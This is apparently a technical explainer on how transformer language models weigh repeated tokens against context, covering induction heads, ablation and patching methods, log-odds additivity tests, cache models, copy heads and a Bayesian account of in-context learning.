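# How language models combine recent repeated content with context

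## How a transformer copies, and how to test whether influences add

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Almost all large language models are transformers, a neural network design that dates from 2017. In these models, a word, phrase or claim that has already appeared in the text usually becomes more likely to appear again. For example, putting the word "calculator" at the start of a prompt makes "calculator" a more likely continuation, even if the rest of the prompt has nothing to do with arithmetic.

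Repetition always acts alongside other influences, including the grammar and topic of the current sentence and the knowledge about the world that the model stored during training. Researchers have explained how these influences combine in three ways. In the first account, each influence adds its own amount to a score. In the second, a repetition is evidence about what sort of text this is, and the model's predictions shift roughly as a statistician's would. In the third, the context determines how much the model copies, so the effect of a repetition depends on what surrounds it. These accounts are readings of the literature rather than organised schools, and several researchers have published support for more than one. Most of the evidence comes from open models of up to about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which are small next to the leading commercial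 systems.

Telling the accounts apart requires some knowledge of how a transformer copies and a definition of "adding" that an experiment could prove wrong.

### From text to scores

Take the prompt "Calculator. The capital of Germany is". The model first cuts it into tokens, units that are each a word or a piece of one. At the end it outputs one number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, which is a raw score. A function called softmax turns the logits, written z, into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

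$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Divide one token's probability by another's and the total cancels, which leaves a relation that everything later depends on:

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = z_A - z_B$$

The quantity on the left is the log-odds of A over B. At 0 the two tokens are equally probable. At +2, A is about 7.4 times as probable as B, and at −4 it is about 55 times less probable. In the example prompt the obvious pair is "Berlin", which stored knowledge favours, and "Calculator", which an experimenter has planted. (The rise in the planted word's score merely because it is there goes by the name of contextual entrainment.)

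The model keeps one vector for each position in the text. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers representing the token at that position, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which layers pass information to one another. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position (here, the one for "is") by a table of numbers called the unembedding matrix to get the logits.

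Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads, which run in parallel. From the vector at every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at each position up to and including that one, and a softmax converts the matches into attention weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the residual stream at the current position. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight from position i to position j, the output is

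$$h_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

An attention head's queries and keys determine where it takes information from, and its values determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two functions are separable, and that the outputs of the heads in a layer are added.

The other kind of layer is the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, a small conventional network that works on one position at a time. Its neurons are nonlinear, so a neuron can respond to a combination of two inputs while barely responding to either alone. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a toy example with the phrase "Nobel Peace". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron that responds only to the two words together raises the score of "Prize".

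The residual stream is a sum, but that doesn't guarantee that influences on the prediction add. They do in one restricted case. Elhage and colleagues show that in a one-layer model with no MLPs, if the attention weights are recorded and held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. This guarantee no longer holds when the weights can change. A new word in the prompt takes attention away from other words, because the weights have to sum to one. In deeper models, it also changes what earlier heads contribute to the queries and keys of later ones. In models that also have MLPs and a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the architecture doesn't settle whether influences add, so this has to be measured.

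### Copying in one step and in two

The simplest kind of copying needs only one attention layer. Elhage and colleagues analyzed a one-layer model without MLPs and found that most of its heads copy, meaning that they raise the logit of whatever token they attend to. By their summary measure, 10 of 12 heads did this to a significant degree. The queries and keys directed attention mostly to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one. But a head uses separate operations to select where to attend and which word to promote, and neither takes the whole combination into account. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

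Any boost that "Calculator" gets in the example prompt probably comes from something like this. The prompt's last token, "is", has not occurred before, so there is no earlier pattern to continue. In the longer prompt "The capital of Germany is Berlin. She repeated it. The capital of Germany is", the last token has occurred before, followed by "Berlin". This text has the form A B … A, where A is "is" and B is "Berlin". The induction circuit continues such a pattern with B. Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in two-layer models, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies it in larger ones.

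The circuit starts at B, before the second A appears. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one directly before it and copies information about that earlier token into the current position. The residual stream at B then encodes both the current token, B, and the previous token, A. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second A encodes the current token, A, while its keys encode the previous-token information copied by the earlier head. The query best matches the key at B's position, because A came just before B, so the head attends there. The value at that position encodes the identity of B, and the head adds this information to the residual stream at the second A, which raises the logit of B.

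The circuit applies the same rule whatever tokens A and B are, rather than looking up familiar word pairs, so it works on strings that never occurred in training. It needs two layers because a single head compares the content of two positions without information about what came next to either. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in their one-layer models. When they changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the preceding position, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary, one-layer models began to show the gain in prediction that they had lacked.

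The rule makes predictions worse when a text departs from its own pattern. Olsson and colleagues tracked a model's predictions of individual tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* during training. Once induction heads had formed, the model got much better at completing the recurring name "Dursleys". It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice come before "Dursley".

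Real heads are also less regular than those in the walk-through. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a lab that replicated the finding, reported in a comment published with the work of Olsson and colleagues that he had replaced the heads' attention with idealised versions in a two-layer model, about the simplest kind that can have an induction head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of what the model loses when that head is missing. For the induction head, the textbook rule of attending to literal A B … A matches (and to the first token of the text) recovered only about 65%, and matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, also seems to have another way to get the same result, in which the early head passes along the position of the previous A and the induction head attends to the position after it.

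### Finding the heads

Researchers can't read these circuits directly from a large model's weights, so they look for heads that behave as expected on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Stored knowledge doesn't help predict random tokens, so if the model predicts the second sequence well, it is copying from the first.

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use a run of n = 50 tokens and average the relevant attention weight over the second copy:

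$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

At position i in the second copy, the same token stood n places earlier, and the token that followed it stood n − 1 places earlier. The score is the share of attention that goes to that following token, so a perfect induction head gets 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores between 0.869 and 0.978 across eight small open models, where a random head would get about 0.011. The length of the run varies between laboratories. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 tokens, which is a much harder test for some models. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters copied less well as the distance between the two runs grew.

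To copy B, a head must promote it as well as attend to it. The copying score measures how strongly a head promotes the token it attends to, using direct logit attribution. This method multiplies the head's output by the unembedding matrix, as though no later layer existed, to find how much the head adds to each logit. Olsson and colleagues do this on 25 random tokens. They subtract the average across the logits, drop the negative values, calculate the attended token's share of the remaining boost, and rescale so that the score runs from −1 to 1. Aoyama and colleagues note that direct logit attribution misses whatever a head contributes through later layers.

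In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copies text literally, which scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another head in the same model, which helps with translation between English, French and German, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. They guess that its copying score is low because later layers have to process its output first.

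Researchers disagree about whether a head needs both scores, prefix matching and copying, to count as an induction head. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that prefix matching is enough, because the ability to copy is spread over nearly all heads and so does little to distinguish them. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads back to the training examples that produced them, reports that the tracing got worse when its probe measured only prefix matching. Aoyama and colleagues found the two scores highly correlated in their own models and mostly reported prefix matching. Prefix matching seems to be enough for claims about where a head attends, but claims about its effect on the next token also need evidence of copying.

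Counts of induction heads are somewhat suspect for the same reason. *Copy-Paste Language Models* counts any head that scores above 0.3 on prefix matching as an induction head, and finds 13 to 15 in its ordinary models and 4 in models built with a separate copying component. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head to pass the 95th percentile on both scores, and 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, do. That is more than the two or three that would pass by chance if the scores were unrelated. But because this cut-off ranks a model's heads against each other, at most 5% of them can pass, even if the model has hundreds of induction heads.

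### What is causal in the 2022 evidence

Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to in-context learning, but the strength of their claim depends on the size of the model. They are often cited for a less careful claim, that induction heads are what lets language models learn from their prompts. They defined in-context learning broadly, as predictions improving as the text goes on, and measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 500th token of a text and the 50th.

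The causal evidence comes from ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, or with its average over many texts, and observing how the model's behavior changes. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single attention heads in models of one to six layers. In the models without MLPs, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning. In the small models with MLPs, the researchers considered it well established that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but had only suggestive evidence that these heads account for most of it.

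Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models, of up to 13 billion parameters, because the compute required grows faster than the model does. Their evidence for these models was mostly that two changes happened at the same time. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, induction heads form abruptly, and in-context learning rises from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4, where it stays. The same thing happened in every model with more than one layer, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the two changes could still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a model may first become able to chain its layers together at this point, with induction heads as just one of the results. Other researchers have since attributed few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, to a different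 set of heads.

The ablation method affects what the results can show about whether influences add. They ran the model once and recorded all its attention weights, then ran it again with the head's output set to zero and the recorded weights forced into place. In a model without MLPs, this amounts to subtracting the head's own terms from the logits, so the measured effect is the head's contribution to a sum. The effect can't be interpreted this way in a model with MLPs, because removing a head can disturb neurons tuned during training to its average output, even when the head was doing nothing useful for the task.

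Later work supports this concern. *Reading Without a Reader* ablated the top induction head in small open models and found that copying got worse, which is causal evidence that the head contributes. But ablating the MLP in the same layer reduced copying as much or more. In Pythia-70m, the copying measure fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup heads that become active when a main head is removed. They cite an experiment in which backup heads made up about 70% of the lost boost, so the ablation revealed only the remaining 30% or so.

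Activation patching is more targeted than ablation. The experimenter saves an internal state from a run on one prompt and substitutes it for the corresponding state during a run on another. For example, if inserting a head's output from "The capital of France is" into a run on "The capital of Germany is" shifts the model's prediction from "Berlin" towards "Paris", the head carries information about the country. Patching preserves what the two prompts have in common, whereas ablation removes everything the head was carrying.

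Neither method can show whether two influences add if it changes only one component at a time. If a prediction needs two heads at once, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, so the two separate losses sum to twice the full effect. If either head is enough on its own, removing one changes nothing, so both seem unnecessary when tested separately. Heimersheim and Nanda call these AND and OR circuits, and warn that patching in the wrong direction can miss components of either kind. To see the interaction, you have to change both components together as well as separately, and the same is true of influences in a prompt.

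### Four prompts

The test for prompts is the two-by-two design that statisticians use to detect interactions. Two influences, each present or absent, make four prompts. For the running example they could be:

| | No planted repeat | Planted repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **Uninformative sentence** | "Window. The next word is" | "Calculator. The next word is" |
| **Informative sentence** | "Window. The capital of Germany is" | "Calculator. The capital of Germany is" |

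The filler word "Window" keeps the layout the same, so that the effect of the planted word does not get mixed up with the effect of having any extra word at the front. For each prompt, record the log-odds L of "Calculator" over "Berlin". Then compute

$$I = L_{\text{both}} - L_{\text{context only}} - L_{\text{repetition only}} + L_{\text{neither}}$$

If I is zero, the influences are additive on this scale, so planting "Calculator" raises its log-odds by the same amount whether or not the sentence requires a capital city. If I is not zero, the influences interact, and the size of each one's effect depends on whether the other is present. The formula is the same even though the two influences here change the log-odds in opposite directions.

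Real measurements never give exactly zero, so an experimenter needs to test many sets of four and decide in advance how close to zero counts as no interaction. An average near zero doesn't by itself show that the influences add, because an interaction could strengthen copying in half the sentences and weaken it in the other half.

A fair test also has to fix in advance which token to score as the repeat. Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so "Calculator" at the start of a prompt and " Calculator" in the middle of a sentence can be different tokens.

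### The same numbers on different scales

The formula works on any scale, but whether the influences add can depend on the scale. In an invented example, two tokens, X and Y, compete, and no other token has any noticeable probability. With neither influence present, the log-odds of X over Y are −4. Context alone raises them by 2, to −2, and so does repetition alone. With both present, the log-odds are 0, which is exactly additive because −4 + 2 + 2 = 0.

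Context and repetition each add 2 to the log-odds of X, whether or not the other is present, but their effects on its probability don't add. The probability starts at 0.018, rises to 0.119 with either influence alone, and reaches 0.50 with both. Each influence alone raises it by about 0.10, so adding the gains predicts only 0.22 for the pair. A chart of these probabilities would therefore wrongly suggest that context and repetition strongly amplify each other.

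When the log-odds start at 0, the illusion is reversed, and on the chart the influences now appear to weaken each other. The probability of X rises from 0.50 to 0.881 with one influence and to 0.982 with both. Adding the gains predicts 1.26, which isn't a valid probability. When the log-odds start at −2, the two scales happen to agree.

| Log-odds with neither | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Prediction from adding probability gains |
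|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.22 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 1.26 |

Log-probability, another common scale, also distorts the comparison. In the case that starts at log-odds of −4, each influence alone multiplies the probability of X by about 6.6, so adding the gains in log-probability predicts a probability of 0.79 with both influences present. The actual probability is 0.50. The same four measurements therefore look amplifying in probability, exactly additive in log-odds and self-limiting in log-probability.

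Accuracy is an even worse measure for testing whether influences add. Suppose the log-odds of X over Y start at −3 and each influence again adds 2. Either influence alone raises the log-odds to −1, so the model still answers Y. Both together raise them to +1, so it answers X. A study that recorded only the model's top answer would find no effect from either influence alone and complete success from both together. An AND circuit would produce the same pattern, but here the influences simply add.

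The argument for log-odds as the default is that each component adds a vector to the residual stream, which, leaving layer normalisation aside, shifts the difference between two logits by some amount. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference but has no easy way of adding a fixed amount of probability. Adding 2 to a logit might raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) similarly notes that taking a token from 99% to 99.9999% requires its logit to rise by 9.22, which is a large change inside the network, although the probability moves by less than one point.

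The choice between probability and logit difference affects published results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used both to measure the same patching experiments on the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, which tested where in a prompt the model recalls a fact. A ratio measuring how much the effect concentrates on the last token of the subject was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference.

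Probability still matters, because a word that goes from 2% to 50% appears in half the outputs, and a user will notice. But influences can reinforce each other in the output without doing so in the mechanism, so a claim that they add is meaningless without a stated scale.

### Why two tokens are safer than one

A rise in the logit of a single token, such as "Calculator", doesn't show that the token became more likely, because logits have no fixed zero. Adding 1 to every logit in the vocabulary leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. If planting a word raises the logit of "Calculator" by 1, "Calculator" may have become more likely, or every logit may have risen by the same amount, leaving the probabilities unchanged.

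Olsson and colleagues subtract the average logit in their attribution scores, which removes any shift shared by all tokens but does not fully solve the problem. Most of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are implausible in any given context, and a component that lowers the logits of thousands of them will raise the centred logit of "Calculator" without changing its logit relative to "Berlin".

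The difference between two logits is unaffected by either, because any change that shifts both logits equally cancels out. This difference is exactly the log-odds between the two tokens, but it doesn't show which logit moved. If the log-odds of "Calculator" over "Berlin" rise from −6 to −3, the planted word might have gained, or the model might have become worse at recalling the capital of Germany. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about the second possibility in particular, since an intervention that simply damages the model flattens its predictions and lowers the score of the top token. Some heads also lower the score of a token that is already both predicted and present in the text, an effect known as copy suppression, which can change either logit. Comparing each token with a third, unrelated one, such as "river", helps to distinguish these cases.

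A different kind of log-odds, $\ln\,(p/(1-p))$, compares one token with all the others combined. With only two candidates, it equals the logit difference. With more candidates the two differ, and influences that add in the logits may not add in the log-odds. Suppose X has two rivals, all three logits start at 0, and context and repetition each add 2 to the same rival's logit. The log-odds of X fall by 1.43 with either influence alone and by 3.33 with both, rather than the 2.87 that adding would give, because the rivals' exponentials are summed before the logarithm is taken. Readers therefore can't tell whether logits add from a results table that lists only the planted word's probability. If the table also lists the rival's probability, they can check by taking the logarithm of the ratio in all four conditions.

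## The view that repetition and context are summed

The case for a sum begins with the residual stream. In the framework of Elhage and colleagues, the vector at the last position is a total of what the heads and MLPs have added, so a researcher who records the run can list all its terms. To get the log-odds of token A over token B, subtract B's entry in the unembedding matrix from A's to get a direction u, and measure how far each component's output $c_k$ points along it:

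$$z_A - z_B = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{copying}} u\cdot c_k \;+ \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{the rest}} u\cdot c_k\right)$$

σ is the factor by which the final layer normalisation scales the vector down. For the prompt "Calculator. The capital of Germany is", the first total comes from heads that attend to "Calculator" and promote it. The second comes from everything else, including the components that recall "Berlin". If the copying heads contribute +3 and the rest −9, and σ is 1, the log-odds of "Calculator" over "Berlin" are −6.

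This split is exact for any single run, however large the model. The copying total also plausibly stays much the same from one sentence to the next. An induction head applies the same rule to any pair of tokens, and the copying heads in one-layer models make whatever token they attend to more likely. If copying heads work the same way on any topic, repetition should add a roughly constant amount to the log-odds.

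The final normalisation makes the sum slightly inexact, because σ depends on the whole vector. Suppose the copying heads add 3 to the log-odds before normalisation and also make the vector 10% longer. In a neutral sentence where the log-odds were 0, they rise to 3/1.1, or 2.73. In a sentence where they were −6, they rise to −3/1.1, or −2.73, which is a gain of 3.27. Although the heads did the same thing in both sentences, the four-prompt test would find an interaction of about half a logit.

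### Adding probabilities and adding logits

Language models summed repetition and context long before transformers existed, but they added probabilities instead of logits. A word that has occurred once in a document is much more likely to occur again. "Tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words on Wikipedia's page about tigers and 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole, according to Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*. Cache language models, which go back to speech recognition research in the late 1980s, exploit this by keeping a list of recent words and mixing its word frequencies with the main model's predictions:

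$$p = (1-g)\,p_{\text{model}} + g\,p_{\text{cache}}$$

The weight g is the share of the prediction that comes from the cache. A repeated word gets a probability of at least g times $p_{\text{cache}}$, whatever the main model predicts.

If a repetition adds $b$ to one token's logit and leaves the others unchanged, it multiplies that token's odds by $e^b$. A token that was unlikely enough beforehand remains unlikely, so adding to a logit doesn't guarantee a minimum probability.

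To compare them, suppose that g is 0.1 and the cache gives "Calculator" a probability of 0.5, so the guaranteed minimum is 5%. In a neutral context, the model alone gives the word 2%, and the mixture raises this to 6.8%. Adding 1.27 to the logit has the same effect. In a context that makes the word very unlikely, the model alone gives it 0.001%.

| Probability of "Calculator" | Neutral context | Context that rules it out |
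|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 0.001% |
| Cache mixture | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Summed logits | 6.8% | 0.0036% |

The two methods agree in the neutral context but differ by a factor of about 1,400 in the context that makes the word unlikely. In log-odds, the mixture's boost grows from 1.27 to 8.57 as the context makes the word less likely, so influences that combine by a mixture would fail the additivity test on that scale. An experimenter can distinguish the two methods by planting a word in sentences that make it unlikely to different degrees and checking whether its probability levels off, as in a mixture, or keeps falling.

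This only works if g and the cache's own predictions stay fixed. If the context can lower g, the minimum disappears, and a mixture can approximate summed logits arbitrarily closely.

### What a fixed weight costs

Grave and colleagues built a version of the cache for neural networks. Their neural cache stores the model's internal state at each earlier position, together with the word that came next. To make a prediction, it compares the current state h_t with every stored state h_i and favours the words that followed the closest matches:

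$$p_{\text{cache}}(w) \propto \sum_{i\,:\,x_{i+1}=w} \exp(\theta\, h_t \cdot h_i)$$

If θ is zero, all earlier positions count equally and the formula reduces to the older word-frequency cache. With a larger θ, it resembles an induction head because it finds an earlier context similar to the current one and raises the probability of the word that came next. Unlike an induction head, it works outside the network, on the output probabilities, and needs no training.

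The cache worked very well on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before transformers. Grave and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a small set of Wikipedia articles, a cache of 2,000 words cut perplexity from 99.3 to 68.9, or about 31%. The gain shrank to about 16% for a network trained on about fifty times as much text.

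Their experiment on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels in which the model must predict the last word, shows how the guaranteed minimum can make predictions worse. In the main set, more than 83% of passages already contain the missing word, and the cache reduced perplexity from 4,088 to 138. In a control set, only 14% do, and the cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129 because it reserved probability for words that didn't recur. The best g differed between the two sets, and Grave and colleagues suggested letting it vary with the model's current state.

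They also tried giving the vocabulary and the cache a common softmax. The formula adds the exponentiated scores, not the logits, so it is still a mixture of probabilities. The cache's weight is its share of the total exponentiated score, which depends on the context. In their validation tests, this did very slightly worse than a fixed weight, at 74.9 against 74.6 on newspaper text.

### A cache on top of a transformer

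Repetition is just as common in transformers' training text. *Copy-Paste Language Models*, from October 2026, estimates that about 60% of the tokens in one popular training corpus have appeared in the preceding 4,000 or so tokens. If a transformer made poor use of these repetitions, a neural cache should help it as it helped the LSTMs.

Adding a neural cache doesn't help ordinary transformers, at least on familiar text. Researchers tested this with three models of 1.7 billion parameters each, which differed in how far back their attention layers could reach. They tuned g and θ for each model on 100 documents and tested on 100 others from the same corpus. The best value of g, the cache's weight in the sum, was never above 0.002, so even a word to which the cache assigned a probability of 1 would be guaranteed only 0.2% in the final prediction. Models trained with a dedicated copying component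 did better.

| Perplexity | Ordinary model | With neural cache | Trained with a copy head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 9.17 | 9.17 | 9.06 |
| Mostly local attention, some full | 9.20 | 9.20 | 9.06 |
| Attention to the last 256 tokens only | 9.65 | 9.63 | 9.24 |

The most likely reason the transformers gain little from a fixed-weight cache is that they already copy and have learned when not to. This is evidence against treating repetition as a constant share of probability, but not against summing logits, because a model that adds its copying to its logits would gain just as little from a cache.

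The documents came from the same source as the training data, which is the least favourable case for a cache. In *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017) found that a much larger cache considerably improved pre-trained models on kinds of text that differed from their training data. Nobody has shown that the weight would stay near zero for a modern transformer reading unfamiliar material. Caches are still used to speed up output. In *Cacheback*, Ma, Gim and Zhong (2025) use one to draft the next few tokens with little computation, and the language model then checks them, so the cache doesn't change the predictions.

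### How the copy head works

The dedicated component in *Copy-Paste Language Models* is a learned mixture that sits beside the ordinary output layer and uses the output vectors of the last transformer layer. It gives each position so far a probability by matching queries with keys, as an attention head does, then adds up the probabilities of positions that hold the same token. The resulting distribution, $p_{\text{copy}}$, assigns probability only to tokens already in the context.

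The network sets the weight afresh at every step. The researchers added an artificial copy token to the vocabulary, which the model never outputs. The probability c that the ordinary output layer gives to this token determines how far the copying route opens. The copy head can also put some probability s on a "sink", a dummy position that stands for having nothing suitable to copy, and this hands the prediction back to the ordinary layer. The final prediction is

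$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}, \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-s)$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary layer's prediction. In a version with 135 million parameters, c averaged 0.21 and s 0.57, so about 9% of the prediction came from copying. But these are averages, and in any particular context λ can be close to zero, so a repeated word has no guaranteed minimum. The two predictions are added, while the context controls how much each one counts.

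This also explains why the layers below the copy head, known as the backbone, form fewer induction heads than ordinary models do. An ordinary transformer has to find the token to copy with an attention head, write its identity into the residual stream and recover it through the unembedding matrix. The copy head finds the token's position and assigns probability to it directly, so duplicating this mechanism in the backbone would improve predictions less. The copy head probably can't replace the whole induction circuit, though, because to continue A B … A with B, it needs a key at B that encodes what came before it, and the backbone has to supply that information.

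Most of the fall from 9.17 to 9.06 seems to come from the copy head training the backbone better, rather than from a good mixing rule. Training improves a network by sending corrections, called gradients, back from the output. In the smallest models, the ordinary output layer compresses the gradients for 49,152 tokens into a vector of 576 numbers and loses over 99% of their magnitude. The copy head compares only the positions in the context, so much more gets through. When the researchers blocked the gradients passing through the copy head but left it otherwise intact, its advantage fell from 0.031 nats to 0.008, about a quarter of its original size. Models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary is small enough to avoid this loss, gained nothing from a copy head even though they used it. Both tests used only one random seed and the smallest model size.

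A comparison of output designs at the same size has a similar limitation. Three ways of mixing probabilities reached perplexities between 15.85 and 15.94, against 16.34 for an ordinary model. A design that adds a pointer score directly to the logits of words in the context reached 16.19. The gap between this design and the other three is far larger than the variation between seeds, but the logit design also calculates its scores differently, averaging over a word's earlier occurrences instead of choosing among positions. The result therefore doesn't show that adding probabilities is better in itself, or how an ordinary transformer, with no copy head, combines copying and context.

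### Do induction heads add up?

In an ordinary transformer, testing whether several copying heads add to one another is easier than testing whether copying adds to context. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran the easier test in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a small model with two attention layers, eight heads in each, and no MLPs. Each training sequence showed two labelled images of handwritten characters, then repeated one of the characters for the model to label. The labels were drawn at random for every sequence, so the model couldn't memorise them and had to copy the right one from the context.

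The trained model was right 99.99% of the time, and all eight heads in the second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads. Singh and colleagues then switched off one head at a time. This made almost no difference except with Head 3, the strongest, and even without it accuracy stayed around 98%. With only Head 3 on, accuracy was also 98%. When they switched heads on one by one, from strongest to weakest, prediction error fell with each addition, even when they left Head 3 out.

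Singh and colleagues call the heads additive, although their accuracies do not add, since Head 3 gives 98%, the others give 98%, and together they give 99.99%. The paper shows that the heads' contributions accumulate and that the heads can substitute for one another. Summed logits would produce both results if each group of heads could rank the right label above the wrong one by itself. But Singh and colleagues measured accuracy and error instead of logits, and steadily falling error is compatible with many ways of combining the contributions.

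In this model, the heads' contributions to the logits have to add, apart from the effect of any final normalisation, so testing this hardly needed an experiment. The heads are in the same layer and run in parallel, so switching one off can't change what the others compute, and no later layer uses their outputs.

Another of their ablations shows that heads in different layers behave differently. Three heads in the first layer are previous-token heads. When the researchers removed all three but forced the second layer to keep its original attention weights, accuracy was 99.85%. When they let the attention weights change and preserved only the values being moved, accuracy fell to 69.87%, where guessing between the two labels gives 50%. The first-layer heads matter because they affect the second layer's attention, and they contribute almost nothing directly to the sum.

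In an informal forum post, an independent researcher working with GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the effects of switching off heads are not additive. Switching off single heads, including induction heads, mostly had no noticeable effect on how repetitive the model's writing was. Switching off the top six induction heads together raised a measure of local repetition by 0.31, while switching off six other heads lowered it by 0.02. The effect peaked after about four heads and then declined. It is odd that removing copying heads increased repetition, and the post doesn't establish why.

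In both experiments, removing one head had little effect and removing many had a large effect. Singh and colleagues described this as additive redundancy, while the GPT-2 researcher described it as a failure to add. The GPT-2 measure is a poor test of addition because it counts repeated tokens in generated text. That count has the same threshold problem as accuracy, and one changed word alters everything after it. Even if the heads' effects on the logits added perfectly, removing them could easily produce the same small and large effects.

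Removing an early head in GPT-2 can change the output of every later layer, so there is good reason to expect that the effects of its heads aren't additive. For heads within a single layer, I would give more weight to the controlled experiment than to the GPT-2 evidence. For large models, I wouldn't favor either.

### A sum within one run

The main objection to the summing view, for a model of any size, is that the list of terms describes one run on one prompt, while additivity is a claim about what happens when the prompt changes. Changing the prompt can change every term, because each component's output depends on the whole input.

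Suppose a single copying head would raise the log-odds of "Calculator" over "Berlin" by 6 if it gave the planted word all its attention. After "The next word is", it might give that word half its attention and add 3 to the log-odds. After "The capital of Germany is", the words "capital" and "Germany" might draw attention away, leaving the planted word with a tenth, so the head adds only 0.6. The logits are an exact sum in both runs, but the repetition has five times as much effect in the first as in the second.

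Supporters of the summing view can reply that the decomposition still narrows the problem down. If the final scaling is held fixed, the interaction in the four-prompt test is itself a sum over components:

$$I = \sum_k \left(c_k^{\text{both}} - c_k^{\text{context}} - c_k^{\text{repetition}} + c_k^{\text{neither}}\right)$$

Here each $c_k$ is a component's contribution to the log-odds in one of the four prompts. The copying head in the example accounts for −2.4 of the total, provided it contributes nothing when the planted word is absent. A head whose attention to the repeated word stays the same in both sentences accounts for zero. Researchers can therefore locate the components responsible for an interaction. Attempts to favour memory or context by scaling particular heads up or down are based on the same decomposition.

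On this reply, the sum still works as a method of accounting, but it no longer implies that I will be zero. That requires the further assumption that copying heads attend to a repeated word about equally whatever surrounds it, or that any differences cancel out. The assumption may hold for a planted word in one family of sentences and fail in another.

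## The view that repetition counts as evidence

A text that opens "Calculator. Calculator. Calculator." is probably one that repeats a single word, and a reader who noticed this would expect "Calculator" next. Some researchers think language models' predictions shift for a similar reason. On this view, the model starts with a prior, which is the odds it learned in training for each kind of text, and adds the evidence from the repetition.

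Evidence adds in log-odds, so the arithmetic resembles that of the summing view. But while a copying head adds to the score of one token, evidence adds to the odds of a hypothesis about the whole text, so it affects every token that the hypothesis makes more or less likely.

### Adding evidence to a prior

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In log-odds, it is a sum:

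$$\ln\frac{p(H\mid x)}{p(\bar H\mid x)} = \ln\frac{p(H)}{p(\bar H)} + \ln\frac{p(x\mid H)}{p(x\mid \bar H)}$$

H is a hypothesis about the text, $\bar H$ is its negation and x is the prompt. The first term on the right is the prior. The second is the evidence, which is positive if the prompt is more probable under H than under $\bar H$. If a prompt contains N independent examples that favour H equally strongly, each adds the same amount, so the evidence is proportional to N.

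Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn this rule into a formula for how a model responds to examples. In most of their experiments, H is the hypothesis that the answers in the prompt come from someone with a certain personality, such as a psychopath. They call the probability of H a "belief". They assume that each answer that doesn't fit a hypothesis lowers that hypothesis's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. Every answer in their prompts fits H and none fits its negation, so the evidence for H should grow in proportion to N.

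Real models learn from long prompts more slowly than this. Earlier studies found that a model's error on the nth example falls roughly as a power law, $A/n^a$ plus a constant. Bigelow and colleagues allow for this with a discount from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which derived it for learning during training. They apply it to the examples in a prompt instead. Adding up the power-law terms gives

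$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{a}} \approx \frac{A}{1-a}\,N^{1-a}$$

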